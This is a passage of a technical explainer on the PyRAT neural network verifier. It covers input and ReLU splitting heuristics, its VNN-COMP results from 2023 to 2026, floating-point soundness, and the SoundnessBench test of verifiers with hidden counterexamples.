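CEA-List's researchers introduced a better rule in *ReCIPH* (2022), short for Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic. An analysis with zonotopes already expresses the output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise, and those weights suggest how much each input matters. ReCIPH multiplies the size of the weight by the width of the input's interval. Some other domains give one formula as a lower bound on the output and a second as an upper bound, with weights w_i and W_i on input i. In general, then, the score in Durand's thesis is

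ρ(x_i) = (u_i − l_i) · |w_i + W_i| / 2,

where [l_i, u_i] is the interval of the input. PyRAT splits the input with the highest score. For a zonotope, w_i and W_i are equal.

After the first pass over the two-input network, x₁ has weight 1 in y and x₂ has weight 0, because the x₂ terms cancel. Both intervals have width 2, so the scores are 2 and 0, and PyRAT splits x₁. On the half where x₁ lies in [0, 1], the weight of x₁ rises to 4/3 and its width falls to 1, which gives 4/3 against 0, so PyRAT splits x₁ again. The widest-interval rule would now choose x₂. (Here that choice would also succeed, but only just, with an upper bound of exactly 2.5 on both parts.)

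Lemesle and colleagues print the score without the absolute value, as a plain sum over the outputs. With that formula, an input that strongly lowers the output would rank below one with no effect, and opposite effects on two outputs would cancel out. When a property requires several conditions to hold together, Durand's version averages the scores over the outputs. If only one condition has to hold, it uses the score for the one closest to being proved.

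Durand compared ReCIPH with the widest-interval rule and with "gradient smear", an older method that bounds how quickly the output can change with each input. All three ran in PyRAT with DeepPoly, a domain that keeps a lower and an upper linear formula for each value. The table gives the total number of analyses needed to prove ACAS Xu properties:

| Property | Networks | Widest interval | Gradient smear | ReCIPH |
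|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH needs about a twentieth as many analyses as the widest-interval rule on properties 3 and 5, but only about a fifth fewer on property 9. Gradient smear does better on property 10, but it has to compute gradients for every box, which took 39 of the 51 seconds in one run for property 4. ReCIPH uses weights that PyRAT has already computed, so its running time falls in proportion to the number of analyses.

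Durand also compared PyRAT with ERAN, the verifier in which DeepPoly first appeared, on the same machine and without parallel processing. PyRAT with ReCIPH took 112 seconds to prove property 1 on all 45 networks, while ERAN with its default splitting strategy took 370 seconds. This comparison isolates the effect of the splitting strategy less well, because the two programs also differ in other ways.

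Input splitting does not depend on ReLUs, so it also works for sigmoid networks. Durand tested a small sigmoid network with seven inputs that detects failures in an offshore platform's mooring lines. ReCIPH reduced the number of analyses from 147 to 5 for one true property and from 1,613 to 23 for another.

The ACAS Xu comparison leaves out false properties, most of which took too long to analyse. Splitting is an inefficient way to find a counterexample, because PyRAT may have to prove the property on many boxes before it reaches one that contains a counterexample. PyRAT's random tests and adversarial attacks usually find one faster.

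For true properties, the bounds generally tighten as the boxes shrink. But with some domains, including DeepPoly, a smaller box doesn't always give tighter bounds, and Durand notes that this removes the theoretical guarantee of convergence. Repeated splits still work well in practice.

### Splitting the ReLUs

Halving each of a network's d inputs once produces 2^d boxes. This gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. Halving only a few of them barely changes the enclosure. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for image classification for this reason.

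*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes an alternative, which is to split the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes, so that a single cut can involve many inputs. In the two-input network, a useful cut is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The first ReLU outputs 0 on one side of this line and passes its input on unchanged on the other. PyRAT gets the same two cases by splitting on the ReLU itself. It can do this in any layer, including deep ones where the boundary between the cases is no longer a straight line in the inputs.

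The algorithm resembles the one for inputs, but instead of boxes, its list contains sets of decisions about ReLUs. The list starts with one empty set. When an analysis is inconclusive, PyRAT chooses an unstable ReLU and makes two copies of the current set. It adds the decision that the ReLU's input is at most 0 to one copy and the decision that it is at least 0 to the other. It then analyses the network again under each set, with the same input box.

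With constrained zonotopes, PyRAT can enforce each decision exactly. If x is the input of the chosen ReLU, the negative case replaces the output with 0 and adds the condition −x ≥ 0. The positive case replaces the output with x and adds x ≥ 0. (Lemesle and colleagues write these conditions in terms of the ReLU's output, but in the negative case the condition has to apply to the input, because the output is always 0.) The multipliers then account for the new conditions as well as the old ones.

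The property y ≤ 2.5 again takes five analyses:

- With no decisions, the upper bound is 3, so the result is "Unknown".
- With the first ReLU off, y is just the second ReLU, which is at most 2, so the property is true.
- With the first ReLU on, y = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The upper bound is still 3, so the result is "Unknown".
- With the first ReLU on and the second off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
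- With both on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

PyRAT didn't have to split the second ReLU in the case where the first was off. The method is practical only because it can stop early like this. Otherwise, n unstable ReLUs could lead to 2ⁿ final cases.

These five analyses also prove the stronger property y ≤ 2, which zonotopes with input splitting can never prove. However small PyRAT makes the box at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative inside it, so the second ReLU stays unstable and the upper bound stays slightly above 2. Input splitting can bring the bound arbitrarily close to 2, but only ReLU splitting reaches it. Lemesle and colleagues claim that ReLU splitting is complete, because the network is linear in each case once PyRAT has fixed every ReLU.

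### Choosing a ReLU

The choice of ReLU matters as much as the choice of input, and there are far more candidates. PyRAT scores ReLU i in layer l as

γ = (δ₊ + δ₋) · α,

where α measures how strongly the ReLU influences the output, and δ₊ and δ₋ measure the effect on the ReLU of fixing it as positive or as negative. With zonotopes, α is easy to find because each unstable ReLU has its own noise symbol, and the symbol's weight in the output shows how much of the final imprecision comes from that ReLU. In the two-input network, ε₃ and ε₄ both have weight ½ in y, and the ReLUs are otherwise symmetrical, so their scores are equal. If the output counted the second ReLU three times, ε₄ would have three times the weight of ε₃, and PyRAT would split the second ReLU first.

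The score doesn't account for how a decision on one ReLU affects the others. Suppose x₁ lies in [0, 1]. The inputs of the two ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is never negative, so if the first input is at most 0, the second must be at least 0. Turning the first ReLU off therefore stabilises the second, and PyRAT needs no further split in that case. PyRAT can detect this with constrained zonotopes, since a multiplier of 1 on the new condition gives a lower bound of 0 for the second input, but only after making the split. According to *Learning to Split* (2025), finding ReLUs that have become stable in this way speeds up verification significantly.

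Some verifiers do more work before each split. According to Durand, α,β-CROWN, a leading competitor of PyRAT, ranks the ReLUs with a fast score, then computes quick bounds for the best candidates and ranks those again. Each decision takes longer, but this can avoid many later analyses. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also describes the choice of ReLU as decisive for the speed of branch and bound. Lemesle and colleagues plan to improve PyRAT's estimate, though they already consider it efficient.

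PyRAT cannot make a sigmoid exact with one split, because a sigmoid doesn't have two linear pieces. Newer methods can still branch on sigmoids to tighten their enclosures. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a branching score that works with general activation functions.

### Results on different kinds of network

The number of unstable ReLUs determines how hard an exact encoding is, and the ReLU version of the mooring-line network has only 75 ReLUs. With hybrid zonotopes, the solver therefore handles at most 75 binary choices in a single problem, whereas input splitting repeats the whole analysis for every box. Using ordinary zonotopes and ReCIPH, Durand counted between 879 and 9,883 analyses for each of four properties of the ReLU network.

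ACAS Xu networks have four times as many ReLUs, and their properties often cover wide ranges of speeds and angles, which tends to leave many ReLUs unstable. But the networks have only five inputs, so splitting the inputs is the natural choice. In the 2024 verification competition, PyRAT split their inputs with ReCIPH, proving 98.5% of the true properties and refuting every false one, according to Durand. Constrained zonotopes can complement input splitting, since smaller boxes shrink the triangles and the constraints remove the part of each parallelogram outside its triangle.

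Input splitting can also work on very large networks if they have few inputs. Each analysis takes longer, but the number of possible cuts stays small. The networks in LinearizeNN, another benchmark in the 2024 competition, approximate a controller and have about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs that vary. PyRAT used ReCIPH on them too and settled every problem. It did the same on cGAN, a set of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs.

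Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so ReLU splitting is the better option for them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that PyRAT splits the inputs of smaller networks with rules such as ReCIPH, and switches to ReLU splitting on a graphics processor for larger ReLU networks. If the permitted change to the image is small, most ReLUs stay stable and a few splits may be enough. A larger change makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so twenty of them can lead to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases.

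The number of inputs is only a rough guide, though. In the 2024 competition, PyRAT also used input splitting on two benchmarks with 400 to 800 varying inputs, according to Durand. One of them, Dist Shift, uses sigmoids as well as ReLUs, so fixing the ReLUs would not have made its networks linear. PyRAT still settled 98.6% of the problems in that benchmark, as many as any other verifier.

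## PyRAT's results in the VNN-COMP competition, 2023 to 2026

The 2024 figures for ACAS Xu, cGAN and Dist Shift come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition whose organisers run all the verifiers on the same problems. PyRAT finished third in 2023, second in 2024, and third in 2025 and 2026. α,β-CROWN won in all four years.

### How the competition scores a verifier

An "instance" is a single verification problem, made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A "benchmark" is a set of related instances. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 186 instances, because it pairs properties 1 to 4 with all 45 networks and each of the other six with one network. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. That leaves 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance, and 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks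 that classify sentences.

The organisers rent the machines from Amazon. Each team chooses one of three types that cost about the same: one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), one with 32 and a GPU, and one with 8 and a different GPU.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The competition has given no bonus for speed since 2024.

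The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input, though the exact test has changed over the years. But if a verifier reports a false property as proved and no other verifier finds a counterexample, it still gets 10 points. SobolBox, an entrant from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, can report a property as true without a proof. It samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and can give this answer if they all satisfy the property. Its developer calls such answers unsound. In 2026 it still got full marks on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, as did PyRAT.

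The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, and they count a negative total as 0. In 2025, PyRAT settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances and got 1850 points against a maximum of 1860, for a score of 99.5. The rescaling makes all benchmarks count equally, but it also makes the effect of an error depend on the benchmark. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, made one error in each of two benchmarks in 2025. On safeNLP, the error lowered its score by 1.4 points. On cersyve, which has only 12 instances, the penalty outweighed the points from 11 correct answers, so CORA scored 0.

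VNN-COMP has had two tracks since 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if fewer than half but at least one do. A tool's final score for a track is the sum of its benchmark scores. The places given here are for the regular track.

### PyRAT's places and scores

In 2023 PyRAT came third of seven, behind α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The table shows the three competitions since then. The 2025 scores use the stricter of two tests for counterexamples, which allowed no numerical tolerance.

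| Year | PyRAT's place | Tools ranked | PyRAT's score | α,β-CROWN's score | Benchmarks with results from PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 1000.8 | 1200.0 | 12 of 12 |
| 2025 | 3 | 7 | 1228.4 | 1566.9 | 15 of 16 |
| 2026 | 3 | 13 | 1813.6 | 2344.0 | 24 of 24 |

PyRAT placed second in 2024 in a ranking that effectively excluded NeuralSAT, a strong rival. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) note in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the scoring penalised CORA and NeuralSAT for correct answers in an unexpected format, and they give updated results in an appendix. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines abstraction with the clause-learning methods of logic solvers. The original scoring credited it with 489 proofs and no counterexamples, and its final score was 0. A year later NeuralSAT came second with 1430.2 points,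 about 200 ahead of PyRAT.

PyRAT also came second in the extended track in 2024, with 398.5 points against 900.0 for α,β-CROWN. In 2026 it came third in that track, with 478.0 against 600.0.

### Proofs are harder for PyRAT than counterexamples

In the regular track of 2025, PyRAT found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN (1018 against 1082), but far fewer proofs (1074 against 1493).

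Most of the missing counterexamples come from one benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers train networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found 50 of them in 2025, and PyRAT settled no instances. On the other 15 benchmarks combined, PyRAT was only 14 counterexamples short.

The pattern was the same the previous year, with 870 proofs against 1292. PyRAT's developers counted about 500 more timeouts for PyRAT than for the winner in 2024, mostly on true properties with large inputs. This is consistent with the difficulty of splitting image classifiers.

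It explains the 2025 results less well. PyRAT was 419 proofs short that year, but only 108 of these were on the two image benchmarks with thousands of inputs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It lost more on three benchmarks with at most a few hundred inputs:

- 154 proofs on NN4Sys, whose networks do jobs inside computer systems, such as finding records in a database
- 102 on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs
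- 41 on SAT ReLU, which turns random 3-SAT problems into networks, much like the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues

These networks are small enough for PyRAT to split, but it didn't finish in time, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

### The 2026 entry

PyRAT caught up considerably on these three benchmarks in 2026. The table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN. The number of true properties in several benchmarks changes from year to year, so the percentages compare better across years than the counts.

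| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | 2025: PyRAT / α,β-CROWN | 2026: PyRAT / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 40 / 194 (21%) | 163 / 194 (84%) |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 9 / 50 (18%) | 39 / 50 (78%) |
| safeNLP | 30 | 331 / 433 (76%) | 387 / 418 (93%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 61 / 100 (61%) | 88 / 127 (69%) |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 68 / 137 (50%) | 75 / 139 (54%) |
| ViT | 3,072 | 83 / 125 (66%) | 70 / 123 (57%) |

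One likely reason is new hardware. In 2024 and 2025, PyRAT's team chose the machine with 64 processors and no GPU, even though their description of the tool already mentioned GPU computation for ReLU splitting. In 2026 they switched to a machine with a GPU, like nine other entrants. Their new description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, adds that PyRAT can use the GPU to run analyses in batches. This should help most where branch and bound produces a great many small problems, which fits the gains on NN4Sys, safeNLP and SAT ReLU. (The description also now limits PyRAT's claim of floating-point soundness to the CPU.)

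PyRAT also overtook α,β-CROWN in speed on the first ACAS Xu instance. In 2025 PyRAT took 13.2 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.45. In 2026 PyRAT took 2.06 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37, and PyRAT was faster on each of the next eleven instances too. The extra speed earned PyRAT no points, since both verifiers settled all 186 instances well within the time limit.

The GPU's share of the improvement cannot be determined, because the software also changed. The team's new support for properties that involve several networks helped PyRAT on the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark in the extended track. PyRAT proved 40 properties there, against 46 for α,β-CROWN and 34 for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. It was the only benchmark in either track on which PyRAT beat Vibecheck.

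Image networks remain difficult for PyRAT. In the regular track of 2026, it completed 396 fewer proofs than α,β-CROWN, and about half of that gap came from image classifiers and an object detector. On ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers, PyRAT did slightly worse than the year before, despite the GPU.

PyRAT's largest shortfall on a single benchmark, however, was on a tiny network. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, and its network has 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties, and PyRAT proved none. This may be partly because each property covers a ring-shaped region between two values of a stability function. A box fits such a region badly, which could make input splitting less effective than it normally is with only six inputs.

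PyRAT did even worse on traffic sign recognition, where it found one counterexample and α,β-CROWN found 36. No tool proved any property on this benchmark. Its networks use the sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so the network's slope provides little guidance for attacks that follow it.

### The rivals' methods

α,β-CROWN keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each value and traces them back through the network to the inputs, whereas PyRAT pushes a zonotope forward. The two lines around an unstable ReLU need not be parallel, as they must be in a zonotope, so α,β-CROWN can adjust the slope of the lower one by gradient ascent to get the best final bound. It also builds the decisions from ReLU splitting into the bounds through further multipliers that it can optimise, and adds "cutting planes", extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations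 of values.

PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both use branch and bound, multipliers and gradient ascent, though PyRAT uses the last two in its constrained zonotopes. α,β-CROWN also has a library that runs its bound computations on a GPU, and it can use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The competition compares complete programs, so we can't tell from the results how much of α,β-CROWN's lead comes from its linear bounds.

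CORA is a more direct comparison because it also encloses outputs in zonotopes. PyRAT beat it by about 240 points in 2025 and 760 in 2026, but CORA entered fewer benchmarks. On the SAT ReLU benchmark in 2025, CORA proved all 50 true properties while PyRAT proved 9. CORA splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time and repeatedly shrinks the set of inputs that might violate the property. Zonotopes can evidently handle those networks when combined with good enough refinement.

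Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second with 2278.6 points, 65.4 behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University "vibe-coded" it in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the program, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (another kind of enclosing set), mixed-integer programming and adjustable ReLU slopes in the style of α,β-CROWN. Its developers think its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver may be new, but the other techniques were already known in the field.

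Vibecheck, a two-month-old program, overtook PyRAT, which CEA has been developing since 2019. It settled 3108 instances in the regular track against PyRAT's 2679, and the organisers found no wrong answers from either. Bak had years of experience with verifiers, including nnenum, and helps to run the competition, so a newcomer to the field might not have got as far with the same coding agent. But if experts can now build a competitive verifier this quickly, a high rank is weaker evidence than it used to be that a tool has years of engineering behind it.

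### How much a rank says

PyRAT placed third in both 2025 and 2026. Its score fell slightly as a share of the winner's, from 78% to 77%, although it clearly improved on the benchmarks kept from 2025. After a vote on which benchmarks to include, the regular track grew from 16 to 24, and the eight additions had all been in the extended track or absent the year before. On the 16 benchmarks that correspond to those of 2025 (some with new instances), PyRAT's 2026 scores total about 1427, or 90% of α,β-CROWN's. On the eight additions, it scored only about half as much as α,β-CROWN, which offset its improvement in the overall figures.

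PyRAT's rank also depends on which other tools compete and how they score. It overtook NeuralSAT in 2026, and would probably have been second if Vibecheck had not entered. It finished 88.1 points ahead of NeuralSAT, which scored 0 on the safeNLP benchmark. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers there, worth 89.2 points after rescaling, but the penalties for 86 wrong answers cancelled them out. Without these penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. The penalties seem reasonable for somebody who needs reliable proofs. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT in 2026, 1639 against 1586, but it also gave 94 wrong answers in total, while the organisers detected none from PyRAT.

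A rival's undetected mistakes can also lower PyRAT's score. On ViT in 2026, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and PyRAT 70. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and its record on CIFAR-100 was much weaker than PyRAT's. ViT excludes instances where an attack found a counterexample, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs, and the organisers had no way to tell whether any of ACT's 200 were wrong. PyRAT scored 35.0 relative to ACT's 100. It would have scored 56.9 if α,β-CROWN had been the top verifier.

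Some benchmarks no longer separate the verifiers, and a high score on them mostly means that the problems are easy. Nine tools got full marks on LinearizeNN in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry from RWTH Aachen University, only tries one kind of attack and then computes bounds without branch and bound. It still settled 1551 instances, and it scored 99.3 on MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, against PyRAT's 97.3.

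The difficult benchmarks are also biased. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track of 2026, and these seven account for half of PyRAT's 530-point deficit. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the team removed every property that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. Harder benchmarks are useful in a competition, but PyRAT's success rate on these two is probably lower than it would be on randomly chosen images. There is no sign that the team designed its benchmarks to hurt its rivals, but they do reflect the problems it researches.

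Tuning is a bigger concern for anyone choosing a verifier. Teams can pick different settings for each benchmark, and PyRAT's team describes choosing the domain and the type of splitting this way. They have to choose before the organisers publish the final test instances, but many benchmarks return every year with the same or very similar networks. An engineer with a new network has no such history to guide the settings. PyRAT's scores therefore show how it performs when its own developers tune it. NeuralSAT's developers advertise that their tool needs no tuning, and Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

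CEA-List also has ties to the competition. Together with the software company MathWorks, it paid for the computation in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Other sponsors covered the costs in 2026, but Girard-Satabin, the CEA-List researcher on the CAISAR team, co-wrote that year's report, as did developers of CORA, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and SuperSimple. Such ties are common in this small field. The organisers score the results automatically and publish the scripts and every tool's raw output, so outsiders can recompute PyRAT's score even though they can't inspect its code.

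## What a PyRAT verdict guarantees

PyRAT's clean record in the 2026 competition means that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its proofs. For an engineer, a verdict's value also depends on the computer's arithmetic and on whether others can check the result.

### The four verdicts

"False" is the easiest verdict to trust, because PyRAT returns a counterexample with it, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. "True" comes with no such evidence, and "Unknown" and "Timeout" don't establish whether the property holds.

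PyRAT searches for counterexamples using random points and adversarial attacks, and users can tune this search or switch it off. Switching it off cannot cause a false proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the search. But PyRAT can then return "False" only if the analysis shows that a whole box of inputs violates the property.

Splitting can also help PyRAT find counterexamples, because it repeats the search in the smaller boxes. On the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark, Lemesle and colleagues refuted 13 properties with a single pass and 47 with constrained zonotopes and input splitting. But on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-100 image classifier, the first search found 12 counterexamples and splitting found no more.

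### When PyRAT is complete

Lemesle and colleagues call PyRAT complete for ReLU networks if it uses branch and bound and has unlimited time. The claim applies to ReLU splitting but not to input splitting, which might never finish on the property y ≤ 2 of the two-input network. The claim does not cover sigmoid networks.

Even for ReLU splitting, the claim needs one more step. Once PyRAT has fixed every ReLU in a case, some inputs may still satisfy the property while others violate it. With no ReLU left to split, PyRAT must then find a violating input. A linear program could do this, but the algorithm in Lemesle and colleagues' paper doesn't include it.

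Completeness doesn't guarantee a verdict within a realistic time limit. With 60 seconds for each of the 60 LinearizeNN properties, ReLU splitting settled only 19, because the networks have up to 500 unstable ReLUs. Input splitting with ordinary zonotopes settled all 60.

### Rounding

So far, all the bounds have been exact numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and each operation rounds its result to fit.

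Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. A network computes y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where x₁ lies in [0, 100] and the other two inputs lie in [0, 0.4]. The property y ≤ 100 is false, since y can reach 100.8. A verifier that adds the three upper bounds from left to right gets these results:

| Rounding | After adding x₂ | After adding x₃ | Conclusion about y ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | 100.4 | 100.8 | Not proved |
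| To the nearest number | 100 | 100 | "Proved" |
| Always up | 101 | 102 | Not proved |

With ordinary rounding, the verifier "proves" a false property. An attack that ran the network with the same arithmetic wouldn't expose the mistake, because the output at the worst input would also be 100. A program that added the two small inputs first would get 0.8 and then 101, which violates the property. The order of additions can differ between processors and software libraries, so the same input can be a counterexample on one machine but not another.

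PyRAT has a sound mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as in the last row of the table, so the exact value always stays inside the enclosure. Users can switch this mode off for speed. The mode works only on a CPU, because PyRAT cannot change the rounding direction on a GPU. Any proofs PyRAT produced on a GPU in the 2026 competition therefore lack this guarantee.

Hybrid zonotopes raise a similar problem. Lemesle and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for them, although they had avoided such solvers for constrained zonotopes partly because of rounding errors.

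Sound rounding also weakens the completeness claim. If the largest possible output exactly equals the threshold, rounding up can push the bound just above it, and PyRAT will never prove the property.

Even in sound mode, a proof applies to the network as an exact mathematical function, while the deployed program rounds its results. If x₂ and x₃ could go up to 0.6 in the example, the true maximum would be 101.2. A program that added from left to right would get 101 and then 102, so it would violate y ≤ 101.5 even though the proof was correct. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the application needs.

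### A test with hidden counterexamples

A programming mistake can also make a verifier give false proofs, and the competition may not catch them. In 2023, Marabou reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no participant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark of 26 small networks trained to have known counterexamples. The networks sort random data with 10 to 75 inputs into two classes. For each network, they planted counterexamples near the edges of ten input boxes. They added ten ordinary boxes so that developers could not assume every property was false.

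The network had two conflicting training goals, to misclassify the planted points and to classify correctly any point an attack might find. The first part of the training objective increased the wrong class's lead only up to 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. The second part trained the network against the attacks from the latest 300 rounds. In tests that trained it against only the newest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

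Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second suite of attacks, and discarded the planted points that the attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. On the two networks they measured, these points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

Each verifier had 100 seconds per property. Combining the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report with the number of counterexamples in each network gives these totals:

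| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 with ReLU splitting, 7 with input splitting | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 with ReLU splitting, 4 with input splitting | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug because both use the library auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small window of pixels with its mean, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

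Lemesle and colleagues write that PyRAT is one of two tools that were correct on this benchmark, which is accurate if the 2024 version of Marabou counts as the other. But neither tool supported the vision transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the 206 counterexamples. PyRAT found none of those 186.

A verifier that always answered "Unknown" would also pass this test. PyRAT proved 34 of the 240 ordinary properties on the networks it supported, but none on the average-pooling and tanh networks, where other verifiers had failed. The test therefore gives almost no information about whether PyRAT handles those two operations correctly.

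The benchmark also misses fairly large errors. Zhou and colleagues put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. In one experiment, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the branch-and-bound subproblems, and had to discard at least 38% before the benchmark exposed any false proof. In another, the bounds had to shrink by at least 26% before it exposed any. Rounding errors are normally far smaller, so PyRAT's result is not evidence that it rounds correctly.

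The 2026 competition used a newer version with two networks and 60 properties. PyRAT proved 14 properties and refuted 7, with no detected errors. Four other tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, also proved 14, which makes a mistake in PyRAT's proofs less likely. But α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, so at least 38 of the properties PyRAT left undecided were false.

### Counterexamples within a tolerance

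In 2025, PyRAT had either no wrong answers or two, depending on how the organisers checked counterexamples. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives two sets of results. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

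Both of PyRAT's alleged errors were on MetaRoom, where an image classifier must give the same answer when a camera moves slightly. Under the strict check, PyRAT got full marks for 97 proofs and 3 counterexamples on the 100 properties. But α,β-CROWN got credit for 5 counterexamples, so the organisers must have accepted contradictory answers on at least two properties. With the tolerance, they counted two of PyRAT's proofs as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell to 68.7.

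A tolerance can make a correct proof count as wrong. Suppose the property is y ≤ 100 and the network's largest possible output is 99.9999995, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, any output above 99.999999 counts as a violation, so the organisers would accept 99.9999995 as a counterexample and penalise the proof.

A tolerance on the inputs can have a larger effect. If the output changes a thousand times as fast as an input, moving that input 10⁻⁶ outside its range can change the output by 0.001.

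PyRAT's two proofs on MetaRoom may therefore have been correct or false by a tiny margin, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

The strict check has the opposite weakness. On SoundnessBench in 2025, α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 properties, while NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 and CORA of 18. Those 30 proofs earned points under the strict check but all counted as wrong with the tolerance, which is much more plausible for a benchmark with planted counterexamples.

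Under the 2026 compromise that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must now satisfy the property's limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any proof of the same property. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot refute a proof.

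The tolerance can no longer cause a correct proof to be marked wrong, but a proof that is false by a very small margin can escape detection. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference run rounds its results, so borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware.

### What the user still has to trust

PyRAT's users can't inspect its source code, so they have to trust that it implements the bounds and the rounding correctly. PyRAT can save its branch-and-bound decisions as a tree. If it split the input, an engineer could give each final box to another verifier as a separate problem. This would be a useful cross-check, but the second verifier could also have bugs.

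The user also has to trust that the ONNX file matches the deployed program. PyRAT analyses the network in the file, while the product may run a compiled or quantised version on a different processor. A mistake in converting sensor readings into the network's inputs can also invalidate the conclusion, even if the proof is correct. PyRAT also rewrites the network before analysing it, and this step could introduce errors.

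### Proofs that another program can check

Some researchers are trying to remove the need to trust the verifier. For each proof, their verifiers produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

Once branch and bound has fixed every ReLU in a case, the conditions form a list of linear inequalities, Av ≤ b, where v contains the network's values. Suppose the property requires gᵀv ≤ β. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate consisting of a list of multipliers λ, for which the checker confirms that

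λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β.

These conditions say that multiplying the inequalities by λ and adding them up gives the desired bound. In the two-input network, take the case where the first ReLU is on and the second is off. Then y = x₁ + x₂, and the conditions include x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 1. The multipliers 1 and 2 give

(x₁ − x₂) + 2x₂ ≤ 0 + 2,

which simplifies to y ≤ 2. Finding the multipliers may take a complicated solver, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions.

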